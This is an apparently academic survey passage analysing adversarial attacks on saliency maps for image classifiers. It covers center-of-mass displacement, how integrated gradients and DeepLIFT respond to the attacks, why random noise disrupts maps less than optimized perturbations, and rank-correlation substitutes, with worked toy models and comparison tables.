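### Does displacement match what people see?

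Ghorbani and colleagues appear to have judged for themselves that displacement best matches visual impressions. In an appendix, they call it the measure "most correlated" with subjective perception, but they report no participants, ratings, or correlation coefficient.

The researchers instead offer examples. They show pictures of an Airedale terrier, a damselfly and a lighter with their maps under all three attribution methods, after random sign noise and after each of the two attacks. To the researchers, the center attack seemed to change the maps most, while noise left their overall shape mostly intact. Readers may well agree, but the researchers knew which attack had produced each map and had designed one of the attacks to move the bright region. A stronger test would be to show people unlabeled pairs of maps, ask how different they look, and check which measure best predicts the answers.

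The claim is still plausible, because when importance shifts only to neighboring pixels, the center of mass hardly moves, whereas top-k intersection overstates the change. But the center of mass can also stay still when the map has obviously changed.

### What the center of mass misses

Two pairs of invented maps each cover a strip of five pixels, numbered 1 to 5. In the first pair, all the importance starts on the middle pixel, and half moves to each end. In the second, importance moves from the left side to the right while the middle pixel keeps its share.

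| Map | Importance of pixels 1 to 5 | Center | Average distance from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, before | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| First pair, after | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Second pair, before | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Second pair, after | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 |

In the first pair, the original top pixel loses all its importance, so the top-k objective with k = 1 would reach its maximum. But the leftward and rightward moves cancel, so D = 0 and the center stays on pixel 3, which now has no importance. A person viewing this map would look at the two ends, so the center of mass does not always show where a user's attention goes. In the second pair, the center moves by 0.6 pixels, but the top pixel stays the same.

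If the subject of a photograph is in the middle and the map scatters evenly over the whole frame, the center of mass stays in the middle. The explanation has become useless, but the measured displacement is close to zero, so a small displacement doesn't show that a map is stable. The attack's objective also gives no reward for scattering importance in all directions, even when that would be the easiest way to ruin the map.

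How far an attack can move the center of mass also depends on where the center starts. It can move at most half the diagonal from the middle of a square image, but could in principle move the full diagonal from a corner. Two maps may therefore be equally easy to disrupt but show different displacements because one subject was closer to the edge.

Measuring the map's spread as well as its center would detect the first of these failures. In the first pair of strips, the average distance from the center rises from 0 to 2. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) includes a similar measure, Concentration, based on the distances between the center of mass and the pixels inside a box around the object, weighted by their attribution scores. The paper uses it to judge how well a map focuses on the object, but the same distances could be compared before and after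 an attack.

More recently, *ARB4WM* (2026) benchmarked attacks on world models, which are networks that learn to predict an environment so that an agent can choose its actions. The attacks aim to disrupt the agent's behavior, and the saliency maps are used only to help explain the effect. In a simulated reaching task, the share of importance on the target region fell under attack, on average across the four models tested. The center of the map moved away from the target in two models, as expected, but toward it in the other two. The center could move closer even as importance left the target if that importance spread out around it, as on the strip. *ARB4WM* recommends reading the distance from the map's center to the target together with the share on the target and the map's entropy, which measures how widely importance is spread. The comparison uses a single video frame, so it shows that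 the measures can disagree but not how often they do.

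## Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT under the same attack

The top-k and center attacks work on any attribution method whose map has usable derivatives, since switching methods changes only the map inside the objective. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps against integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, as they did against the simple gradient. Both methods used the pixel-by-pixel average image as the reference for CIFAR-10 and a uniform image in the average color for ImageNet.

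### Differentiating the path sum

Integrated gradients average the gradient over M points between the baseline x′ and the image x, then multiply by x − x′. Let Hₖ be the input Hessian at path point k and ḡⱼ the average gradient for pixel value j. When the attacker changes pixel value i, the attribution of j before normalization changes at the rate

∂IGⱼ/∂xᵢ = [i = j] × ḡⱼ + (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (1/M) × Σₖ (k/M) × Hₖ[j, i]

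The bracket is 1 if i and j refer to the same pixel value and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from the change in the pixel's distance from the baseline. The second comes from the change in the gradients along the path and requires second-order information at all M points.

Each step of the attack needs only the product of each Hessian with one list of weights, which automatic differentiation can compute with a small multiple of the computation an ordinary gradient takes. The attacker therefore never has to write out a full Hessian, which would have more than 22 billion entries for SqueezeNet's roughly 150,000 pixel values.

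Even so, an attack with M = 100 and 300 steps needs 30,000 such products per image, compared with 300 for the simple gradient. If each took 10 milliseconds, attacking one photograph would take 5 minutes instead of 3 seconds, and attacking all 512 ImageNet photographs at a single budget would take about 43 hours instead of 26 minutes. The path points are independent, so a computer with enough memory can process many at once, but the total computation stays the same.

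An attacker can reduce computation by using fewer path points, but the attack then optimizes a rougher version of the map. *Robust Attribution Regularization* reports that the search for damaging perturbations was the slowest part of its training method, so it used 5 or 10 points for the search and 50 for updating the network. Its path ran from the original image to the altered one, not from a baseline. An attacker can also target the simple gradient map instead, and the damage may transfer, as it did when Wang and colleagues tried this with the center attack.

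The softplus substitution is still necessary. In a ReLU network every Hₖ is zero almost everywhere, so differentiating the sum point by point leaves only the first term and gives the attacker no information about how to alter the gradients. This derivative omits the effect of shifting the places where the path crosses from one linear region to the next, which happens when the image moves and changes the exact integral.

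### Why integrated gradients should resist more

The formula gives several reasons to expect smaller changes, though these are theoretical. The factor k/M means each path point moves by only a fraction of the perturbation. With ε = 8, the point a quarter of the way along the path moves by at most 2 brightness steps and the midpoint by at most 4. If the Hessian were constant along the path, the average gradient would change about half as much as the gradient at the image.

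Averaging also reduces the effect of sudden gradient changes in a ReLU network. Suppose a unit is active at only the last 2 of 100 points on the path to the image. A perturbation that switches it off removes its whole contribution to the simple gradient, but only 2 percent of what it could contribute to the average if it were active at every point. To do more damage, the attacker needs a single perturbation that pushes the gradients in the same direction at many points, even though it barely moves most of those points.

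However, a smaller change in the average does not guarantee a more stable map, because the attack is judged on normalized scores. If the original gradients point in different directions along the path, they cancel one another too, and the average shrinks along with the change. Averaging helps only to the extent that the original gradients agree along the path.

The remaining factor, x − x′, hardly changes for most pixels. If a pixel value is 100 steps from the baseline, a budget of 8 can alter the factor by at most 8 percent. The maps before and after the attack therefore share a pattern that comes from the photograph itself, which should keep their rankings similar even if the network's gradients are completely different. Some of the measured stability may come from this shared pattern and so be rather uninformative. The factor can change much more for pixels close to the baseline. Moving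 a value from 2 steps away to 10 multiplies its factor by five. Such pixels start with little importance, but an attacker can use them to draw importance away from others.

### Differentiating DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces each nonlinearity's slope with a multiplier, the change in the unit's output since the reference divided by the change in its input. Ghorbani and colleagues do not describe how they differentiated this rule, but its derivative follows from the definition. The reference image stays fixed, so z′ is a constant and only z responds to the perturbation:

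∂m/∂z = (f′(z) − m) / (z − z′)

The following table shows how the multiplier of a ReLU responds for two values of the reference input.

| Unit's input z | Ordinary slope | Multiplier if z′ = −1 | Multiplier if z′ = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When z rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the ordinary slope jumps from 0 to 1. With a reference input of −1, the multiplier rises only to 0.09. But if the reference input is very close to zero, the multiplier changes almost as abruptly as the slope. How well DeepLIFT resists an attack should therefore depend on how many units the reference image leaves near their switching points.

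The table also shows that the multiplier keeps changing as z grows, so an attacker can follow its gradient even in an unmodified ReLU network. This holds only for units whose inputs have opposite signs for the image and the reference. If both inputs are positive, the multiplier is always 1, and if both are negative, it is always 0. Softplus gives these units a nonzero derivative too.

To attack the whole map, the attacker runs the reference through the network once and stores the activations. Each step then requires a forward pass for the altered image, a backward pass with the multipliers, and another pass that differentiates the objective through both. This takes about as much computation as attacking the simple gradient, or roughly a hundredth as much as attacking integrated gradients with M = 100.

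Two programming details can weaken the attack without any warning. When z and z′ nearly coincide, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the code has to use the limit f″(z)/2 instead. If the software treats the multipliers as constants when it differentiates, it drops the term the attacker needs to work out how to change them, and the map would look more robust than it is.

In theory, neither method has a clear advantage. Integrated gradients includes early path points that respond less to a change in z, and each DeepLIFT multiplier includes slopes near the reference that also respond less.

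### The order of the methods in experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of the three methods to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, this held for top-1000 intersection, Spearman's correlation and center-of-mass displacement. They show the comparison only as curves.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* reports results for two of the methods. The integrated gradients columns below repeat the earlier results for ordinarily trained networks, and the simple gradient columns come from attacking the same networks with the same settings. Because results varied between runs on graphics processors, the researchers ran the attack three times per image and kept the most damaging one.

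| Dataset | Top-k intersection, simple gradient | Top-k intersection, integrated gradients | Kendall's τ, simple gradient | Kendall's τ, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17% | 47% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22% | 39% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| GTSRB | 51% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Flower | 7% | 8% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients did better in all eight comparisons, but its advantage varied widely. On the flower photographs the two intersections were almost equal, probably because neither could fall much further. Those images have 128 × 128 pixels, so two unrelated maps with one score per pixel would share about 6 percent of their top 1,000 pixels.

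A search that uses no derivatives avoids the problems with softplus and with differentiating the Rescale rule. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested several attribution methods with such a search, a genetic algorithm that starts from 1,000 randomly altered images. For up to 500 rounds, it favors the images that keep their label and have the most changed maps, then recombines and mutates them. On 100 MNIST digits, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients resisted best, while two methods without a reference, guided backpropagation and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values), did badly. Huang and colleagues credit the reference point, which helps DeepLIFT and integrated gradients avoid abrupt changes in the gradient. They also warn that averaging may keep a map the same when a perturbation has changed the label, which a user would want to notice.

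Mehrpanah and colleagues published results for more methods and networks in May 2026, and in these DeepLIFT is usually more stable than integrated gradients. They measured the distance between unit-length maps, so lower numbers mean more stable maps. The table gives averages over 500 images for networks trained without special protection. STL10 and Imagenette are ten-class photograph datasets, and ViT networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

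| Dataset and network | Simple gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 ± 0.26 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.29 ± 0.26 | 0.30 ± 0.26 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.14 |
| STL10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| STL10, ViT-Tiny | 0.69 ± 0.28 | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |
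| Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

These figures also partly test the reasoning about integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero and a single path point, integrated gradients become gradient × input, which keeps the stable factor (the input) but doesn't average gradients along a path. In five of the six rows, multiplying the gradient by the input made almost no difference to sensitivity, while integrated gradients were 40 to 70 percent less sensitive than gradient × input. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from averaging along the path, at least by this measure. ResNet-50 is the exception, but there is reason to distrust that row, as discussed below.

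The error bars on CIFAR-10 overlap heavily, but they appear to show the spread between images, not the uncertainty of the average. If so, the standard error of each average is below 0.01. The gap of 0.05 on ResNet-18 is then too large to be due to chance in the choice of images, while the gap of 0.02 on ViT-Tiny is less certain, particularly after rounding. The paper's significance tests compare training methods, not attribution methods.

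DeepLIFT has a lower average on ResNet-18, but its spread of 0.13 is more than twice its average of 0.06, so a minority of images must have changed far more than the rest. For example, 95 percent of the images scoring 0.03 and 5 percent scoring 0.63 would produce these numbers. Someone who cares most about the worst cases might still prefer integrated gradients, whose spread is half as large.

### Why the two orderings may differ

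The 2017 and 2026 experiments measure stability differently. The distance between scaled maps depends mostly on the largest scores, while Spearman's correlation weights all ranks equally. If four pixels score 10, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 before an attack and 10, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 after it, the distance is only 0.03, but Spearman's ρ falls to 0.2. DeepLIFT could therefore be more stable on one measure and less stable on the other. The 2026 measure also keeps the sign of each score, which Ghorbani and colleagues discard.

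The two studies also use different networks, and their maps explain different quantities, the class score in the first and the log-probability in the second. Mehrpanah and colleagues limit the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change in each pixel, and their attack takes 10 steps instead of 300. Such a short attack may end long before it reaches the worst perturbation, and the shortfall may differ between methods. DeepLIFT would also look more stable than it is if their code did not differentiate fully through its multipliers, though nothing in the paper indicates such an error. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT's robustness is at least partly real, since their search needs no derivatives, but their tests used small images of digits.

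On ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that random perturbations changed integrated gradients maps by 0.20 on average, twice the 0.10 that the short attack achieved. For gradient × input, the figures were 0.25 and 0.12. The worst perturbation of a given size can't do less damage than the average one, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed much stronger ones. The tie between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT under the attack is therefore weak evidence that they are equally robust. Under the random perturbations, DeepLIFT was much more robust than integrated gradients, with a score of 0.07.

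Integrated gradients may also have less of an advantage over the simple gradient when the perturbation isn't optimized. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared maps before and after adding random noise and found the simple gradient the most vulnerable, but the results for integrated gradients looked broadly similar.

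## Random sign noise: why it disrupts less than an optimized perturbation

Random noise also changes a saliency map, so an attack has to be compared with noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues used random sign noise as their control, moving every pixel value up or down at random by exactly ε.

If anything, using random sign noise as the control favors the noise. It changes every pixel value by the full amount the budget allows, whereas an optimized perturbation may change some by less. No perturbation within the budget has a greater Euclidean length than the noise, so if an attack does more damage, the reason must be its pattern of increases and decreases.

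### What noise did to the maps

At ε = 8, the noisy maps shared just under 30 percent of their top 1,000 pixels with the originals. This is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so they could still have a lot in common with the originals.

The saliency maps also mostly kept their overall shape, although Ghorbani and colleagues note that small bright patches appeared and disappeared. The noise would probably not change the conclusion of a user who only checks which part of the photograph the map highlights, but it might for a user who relies on the scores of individual pixels.

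The 2018 revision gives this result less emphasis than the 2017 version. The 2017 abstract says that even small random perturbations can change feature importance, then describes systematic ones. The 2018 abstract describes only the systematic perturbations, though the under-30-percent figure stays in the paper.

The gap between noise and optimized perturbations was clearer in a companion experiment on influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring the training images that contributed to it. Ghorbani and colleagues tested 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers on a network whose last layer they had trained on 1,000 images. Noise of about ε = 10 lowered the rank correlation between the original and new scores only to 0.8 and generally left the most influential images in place. A one-step attack at ε = 8 left only two of the top five in place on average, and the new scores were essentially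 uncorrelated with the original ones.

### How noise and optimization move a single unit

For simple gradient maps, the difference comes from the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score S. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

The formula is exact when H is averaged along the straight line from x to x + δ, and the analysis in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* starts from this exact form. In a linear model H is zero, so neither noise nor an attack can change the gradient.

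The simplest model whose gradient varies with the image x has one unit, S = g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is w × g′(w·x), and a perturbation δ changes this by about w × (w·δ) × g″(w·x). The image and the weights are fixed, so the size of the change depends only on w·δ, the amount by which the perturbation shifts the unit's input.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose δ = ε × sign(w). Every pixel value then pushes the unit in the same direction, and the total shift is

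ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

With random signs, some values push the unit up and others push it down. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

Suppose the unit weights four pixel values by 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The optimized perturbation shifts the unit by 2ε. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, two produce a shift of size 2ε, eight produce ε and six produce none. Random noise therefore typically shifts the unit by ε, half as much as the optimized perturbation, and matches it in size one time in eight. Each additional pixel value doubles the number of patterns, but only two patterns align the contributions of all the values, so for a photograph the chance of drawing one of them is effectively zero.

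The advantage of optimization over noise is the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the weights look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, their average size is s√(2/π), so ‖w‖₁ ≈ ds√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ ≈ s√d. The ratio is then

‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π)

A 224 × 224 image with three color values per pixel has d = 150,528, which gives a ratio of about 310. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the ratio is about 44.

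The ratio depends on how many pixel values a unit takes as input. If all the weights are the same size, the ratio reaches its maximum of √d, or 388 for the larger image. Many units in the first layer of an image network take input from only a 3 × 3 patch in three colors, so their ratio can't exceed √27 ≈ 5.2. Units in later layers combine information from larger areas, so the estimate of 310 suits them better, at least if their response to the image is roughly linear over the range of the perturbation.

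Ghorbani and colleagues use the same one-unit model to explain why larger images should be more fragile. They assume that data preprocessing and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keep ‖x‖₂ and ‖w‖₂ from growing with the number of pixels. The shift from noise, ε‖w‖₂, then stays the same as images get larger, but the optimized shift, ε‖w‖₁, grows roughly as √d. The assumption about ‖x‖₂ is questionable when ε is a fixed number of brightness steps, because adding pixels at the same brightness increases ‖x‖₂. If the weights shrink to compensate, the optimized shift may not grow. The ratio of 310 doesn't depend on this assumption, because scaling all the weights changes both shifts by the same factor.

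### Why one unit cannot reorder a map

The one-unit model explains how a perturbation can change the gradient, but not how it can change a ranking. Dividing the change in each pixel's score by the score itself gives

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The individual pixel's weight cancels out, so every score changes by the same percentage. The normalized map is |wⱼ|/‖w‖₁ for every image and perturbation. Top-k intersection stays at 100 percent, both rank correlations stay at 1, and the center of mass doesn't move.

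Ghorbani and colleagues describe this network as susceptible to attacks on its interpretation, which is true of the raw gradient but not of the normalized maps in their experiments. They do acknowledge that in a one-unit network, the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the score most, so an attacker can't disturb the explanation independently of the prediction.

Reordering the pixels requires at least two units that respond differently to the perturbation.

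### A two-unit model that does scramble

Take a network with 10,000 input features and the score

S = softplus(u₁) + softplus(u₂)

The first unit takes the first 5,000 features as input, and the second takes the rest. Each weight is +1/√5000 or −1/√5000, so ‖w‖₂ = 1 for each unit. For the original input, u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = −0.5.

The slope of softplus is 0.622 at 0.5 and 0.378 at −0.5, so every feature of the first unit scores higher than every feature of the second. The first 5,000 features are therefore the top 5,000, and they hold 62.2 percent of the importance.

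The attacker wants to lower u₁ and raise u₂. With a budget of ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps if the features are pixel values from 0 to 1), the optimized perturbation shifts each unit by

0.01 × 5000/√5000 ≈ 0.707

This is enough to swap the two units' ranks. With random signs, the 5,000 small changes to each unit mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of 0.01.

| Perturbation | u₁ | u₂ | Share of first 5,000 features | Score S | Top-5,000 intersection |
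|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | −0.500 | 62.2% | 1.448 | |
| Random signs, typical range | 0.50 ± 0.01 | −0.50 ± 0.01 | 62.2 ± 0.2% | 1.448 ± 0.007 | 100% |
| Optimized to change the map | −0.207 | 0.207 | 44.8% | 1.397 | 0% |
| Optimized to lower the score | −0.207 | −1.207 | 66.1% | 0.857 | 100% |

The perturbation that targets the map replaces all of the top 5,000 features but lowers the score by only 3.5 percent. Random signs replace none of those features. To swap the two groups, they would have to close a gap of 1 between u₁ and u₂, about 70 times the change they typically cause in that gap.

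Random sign noise can also swap the groups if ε is large enough. An optimized perturbation swaps them once ε exceeds about 0.0071, but random signs need ε ≈ 0.71, a hundred times as much, to have even a 16 percent chance. The factor of 100 is √d for d = 10,000.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's label, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along the line that leads straight to the boundary between two classes. The rule holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary is flat enough. For one ImageNet network, √d was about 400, and the random noise needed to change the label of a sample photograph was clearly visible.

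The theorem is about labels, but it fits the two-unit model exactly, because the inputs where the two groups of features swap places (u₁ = u₂) also form a flat boundary. In a deep network, the inputs where two pixels swap ranks probably form a much less flat surface, so the theorem may not apply.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random perturbations. They picked m directions at random and searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation that combined them. Its length was about √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is 1 percent of d, the perturbation has to be only 10 times as long as the minimum, however large the image. On two ImageNet networks, the average over 1,000 images was within 4 percent of this prediction. An attacker can therefore overcome most of the weakness of noise by optimizing over a small random sample of directions.

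### Why real networks show a smaller gap

The factor of 310 applies to one unit. In a real network, noise disturbs many units at once, and the small changes add up.

For random signs, the squared length of Hδ is on average ε² times the sum of all the squared entries of H. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm, ‖H‖_F, so the typical change in the gradient has length ε‖H‖_F. The worst perturbation of the same Euclidean length, ε√d, lies along the direction to which the gradient is most sensitive, and the change has length ε√d × |λ₁|, where λ₁ is the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. The advantage of optimization is therefore

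√d × |λ₁| / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

With one unit, only λ₁ is nonzero and the advantage is √d, or 388. (The earlier figure of 310 is lower because a perturbation with equal steps can't match the varying sizes of Gaussian weights.) If 100 eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero, the advantage falls to 39, and with 10,000 it is less than 4. Optimization beats noise by a wide margin only if the gradient is much more sensitive in a few directions than in the others.

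*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* proves that keeping the Frobenius norm small also limits how far any perturbation can move a gradient map. This guarantee covers the worst case, but the same norm describes the typical damage from noise. To first order, then, if random signs barely move a network's gradients, an attack can move them at most √d times as far. Because √d is large for a photograph, the attack could still do much more damage than the noise.

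Mehrpanah and colleagues measured both kinds of change on their unprotected networks, again using the average distance between unit-length maps. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based version of the class activation maps described earlier.

| Network and attribution method | Optimized perturbation | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, simple gradient | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.01 |
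| ViT-B/16, simple gradient | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.06 | 0.01 |

For the simple gradient, optimized perturbations did only two to three times as much damage as noise, but the distance measure limits how large this ratio can be. The distance never exceeds 2, so since noise already moved the map by 0.23, no attack could do nine times as much damage. Two unrelated maps would be about 1.41 apart, which is only roughly six times 0.23.

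The measured gap would also be too small if the 10-step attack was weak or the random perturbations were larger. These are the same two explanations suggested earlier for the odd integrated gradients result on ResNet-50.

The gap is much wider for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, at roughly 20 to 1, though this ratio is imprecise because one of the figures is only 0.01. Grad-CAM averages gradients over many positions and produces a coarse map. Random fluctuations tend to cancel in that average, but an optimized perturbation can push many positions in the same direction. So a method that averages a lot may look very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

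### Random samples do not find the worst case

Some researchers nevertheless use random perturbations to estimate the worst case because they are easy to generate and need no second derivatives. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients that limits the influence of erratic gradients along the path. The paper evaluates it with three stability measures, each based on the largest change in the map within a given perturbation budget, either in absolute terms or relative to the size of the perturbation. The researchers estimate that maximum by drawing 50 random perturbations for each of 100 ImageNet images and keeping the largest value.

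In the two-unit model, this procedure would miss almost all of the shift an attacker could cause. The largest of 50 random shifts to a unit would typically be about 0.025, compared with 0.707 for the optimized perturbation. More samples would hardly help, since the largest of a million would still be only about 0.05.

Myana and colleagues also tested perturbations in adversarially chosen directions and found that their method kept its advantage, which supports their ranking of the methods. But their main stability figures are better read as estimates of how maps respond to ordinary noise, which may be what a user needs if they are worried about a grainy camera rather than an attacker.

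### Near-ties at the cutoff

Although the noise moves each unit very little, it displaced more than 700 of the top 1,000 pixels. This is partly because many pixels near the cutoff probably have almost equal scores, so a tiny change can push a large number of them across.

The two-unit model shows this if the units start closer together. With u₁ = 0.005 and u₂ = −0.005, the first 5,000 features hold 50.1 percent of the importance and the others 49.9 percent. Random signs with ε = 0.01 now reverse the ranking of the two groups about 24 percent of the time. When they do, top-5,000 intersection falls from 100 percent to zero, although hardly any importance has moved.

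Near-ties also explain how the top pixels can change while the overall shape stays the same. For example, a photograph might have 4,000 pixels on a dog with nearly equal scores, all higher than any score in the background. The top 1,000 pixels would be only slightly ahead of the other 3,000. If noise completely reshuffled the 4,000 but lifted no background pixel above them, an average of 25 percent of the original top 1,000 would stay in the top 1,000. That is close to the result for noise at ε = 8, and the bright region would still be on the dog.

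An attack could produce the same 25 percent by moving most of the importance into the background. Top-k intersection is the same in both cases, which is one reason noise can look as strong as an attack under the usual ranking metrics.

Most maps are less uniform than the imaginary dog's, so near-ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose instead that 50,000 scores follow an exponential distribution, with many faint pixels and a few bright ones. If noise changes each score by a random error that is typically one tenth of the cutoff score, about 84 percent of the top 1,000 pixels will stay in the top 1,000. The overlap falls to about a third when the typical error is half the cutoff score, or twice the average score. Unless real scores are bunched much more tightly than this, noise at ε = 8 must have changed many individual scores substantially.

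*SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive attribution methods are to their settings, provides evidence that random noise can scramble feature rankings. It added a large amount of random noise to images and compared the gradient maps before and after, for ordinary classifiers and for classifiers trained to resist attacks on their labels. The average Spearman correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the resistant classifiers. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average for the ordinary classifiers must have been below 0.03, which means the noise almost completely destroyed their original rankings.

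### Why the label can survive

An optimized perturbation affects a network much more strongly than noise does, but in the two-unit model it doesn't have to change the label, because changing the map and changing the score require different patterns. Lowering u₁ and raising u₂ reverses the ranking but reduces the score by only 0.05, because the effects on the score mostly cancel. Lowering both units reduces the score by 0.59 and leaves the ranking the same.

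Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the angle between two directions in a real network: the gradient of the score, along which the score changes fastest, and the first singular vector of the input Hessian, along which the gradient map changes fastest. According to their histogram, the two directions are generally orthogonal.

An angle near 90 degrees means that the first small step of an attack along the singular vector has little effect on the score. For a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d at an angle θ to the score gradient, the change in the score is approximately

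ε√d × ‖∇S‖₂ × cos θ

Random sign noise typically changes the score S by ε‖∇S‖₂. The optimized perturbation changes it √d × cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and ∇S. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

| Angle to the score gradient | Effect on the score compared with random signs |
|---|---|
| 0° | 55 times |
| 60° | 28 times |
| 84° | 5.8 times |
| 89° | 0.97 times |
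| 90° | none |

An attack at 89 degrees changes the score about as much as noise does, even if it changes the map far more. An attack at 84 degrees changes the score nearly six times as much as one at 89 degrees, so small departures from a right angle matter.

The histogram shows that the two sensitive directions are not closely aligned, whereas in a one-unit network they would be. This lack of alignment is enough for an attacker. It isn't evidence that training has given networks a special separation between explanations and predictions, because two directions chosen independently at random in 3,072 dimensions almost always meet at nearly 90 degrees, with a typical deviation of about 1 degree.

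The angle also describes only the attack's initial direction, which can change over 300 steps. The label depends on the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score, so an image already close to a class boundary may change its label after a small drop in the predicted class's score.

In the experiment on influence functions, even at the largest budget, noise changed the network's confidence by less than 1 percent on average, and the attack changed it by less than 5 percent. The attack may have disturbed the prediction somewhat more than noise did, but it disturbed the prediction much less than the explanation.

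## Attacking the ranking itself: substitutes for Spearman and Kendall correlation

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues optimize either the share of importance on the original top pixels or the position of the center of mass. The researchers use rank correlation only afterward, to compare the finished maps. They report Spearman's ρ, while most later papers report Kendall's τ.

### Why ranks give an attacker no direction

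A pixel's rank is one plus the number of pixels that score higher. Suppose three pixels score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. Raising the second score to 0.299 changes no rank, so ρ and τ both stay at 1, but raising it to 0.301 swaps the first two pixels, and ρ drops to 0.50 and τ to 0.33. The derivative of either correlation with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist where two scores cross. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is also zero, no matter how sensitive the map is to the image.

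This problem is separate from the flat regions of ReLU networks. Replacing ReLU with softplus lets the map change smoothly with the image, but the ranks still change in jumps as the map changes. A gradient attack on the ranking needs smooth substitutes for both ReLU and the ranks.

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the rank measures with Pearson's correlation r between the two maps. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so this amounts to using the scores instead of their ranks. The attack maximizes 1 − (r + 1)/2, which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. It keeps the ReLU map and uses softplus only for the second derivatives. The measured robustness depended significantly on how closely softplus approximated ReLU, so even a good substitute for the ranks doesn't remove the error from this approximation.

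### What the attacks behind reported Kendall values optimize

Ivankay and colleagues use the Pearson attack only to produce altered images for training. They test the trained networks with the top-k attack and report Kendall's τ and top-k intersection.

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) describes its attack more confusingly. The main text gives the dissimilarity function as Kendall's correlation on the top-k pixels, "as in" Ghorbani and colleagues, who never used Kendall's correlation as an objective. The appendix again names Kendall's correlation for every dataset, but then lists settings for the top-k attack, which for flower photographs are k = 1,000, ε = 8 and 100 steps of size 1.

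They almost certainly ran the top-k attack. Kendall's correlation has no useful gradient, and maximizing it would make the maps more alike. Their results for ordinarily trained networks also match the top-k attack results in *Robust Attribution Regularization* on all four datasets.

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) also takes its attack settings from *Robust Attribution Regularization*. Wang and Kong (2022) report running 200 steps of the top-k attack.

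| Paper | What the test attack optimizes | Ranking measures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Share of the original top pixels, or displacement of the center | Spearman, top-k |
| Singh and colleagues | Share of the original top pixels (presumably) | Kendall, top-k |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Share of the original top pixels | Kendall, top-k |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Share of the original top pixels (almost certainly) | Kendall, Spearman, top-k |
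| Wang and Kong (2022) | Share of the original top pixels | Kendall, top-k |

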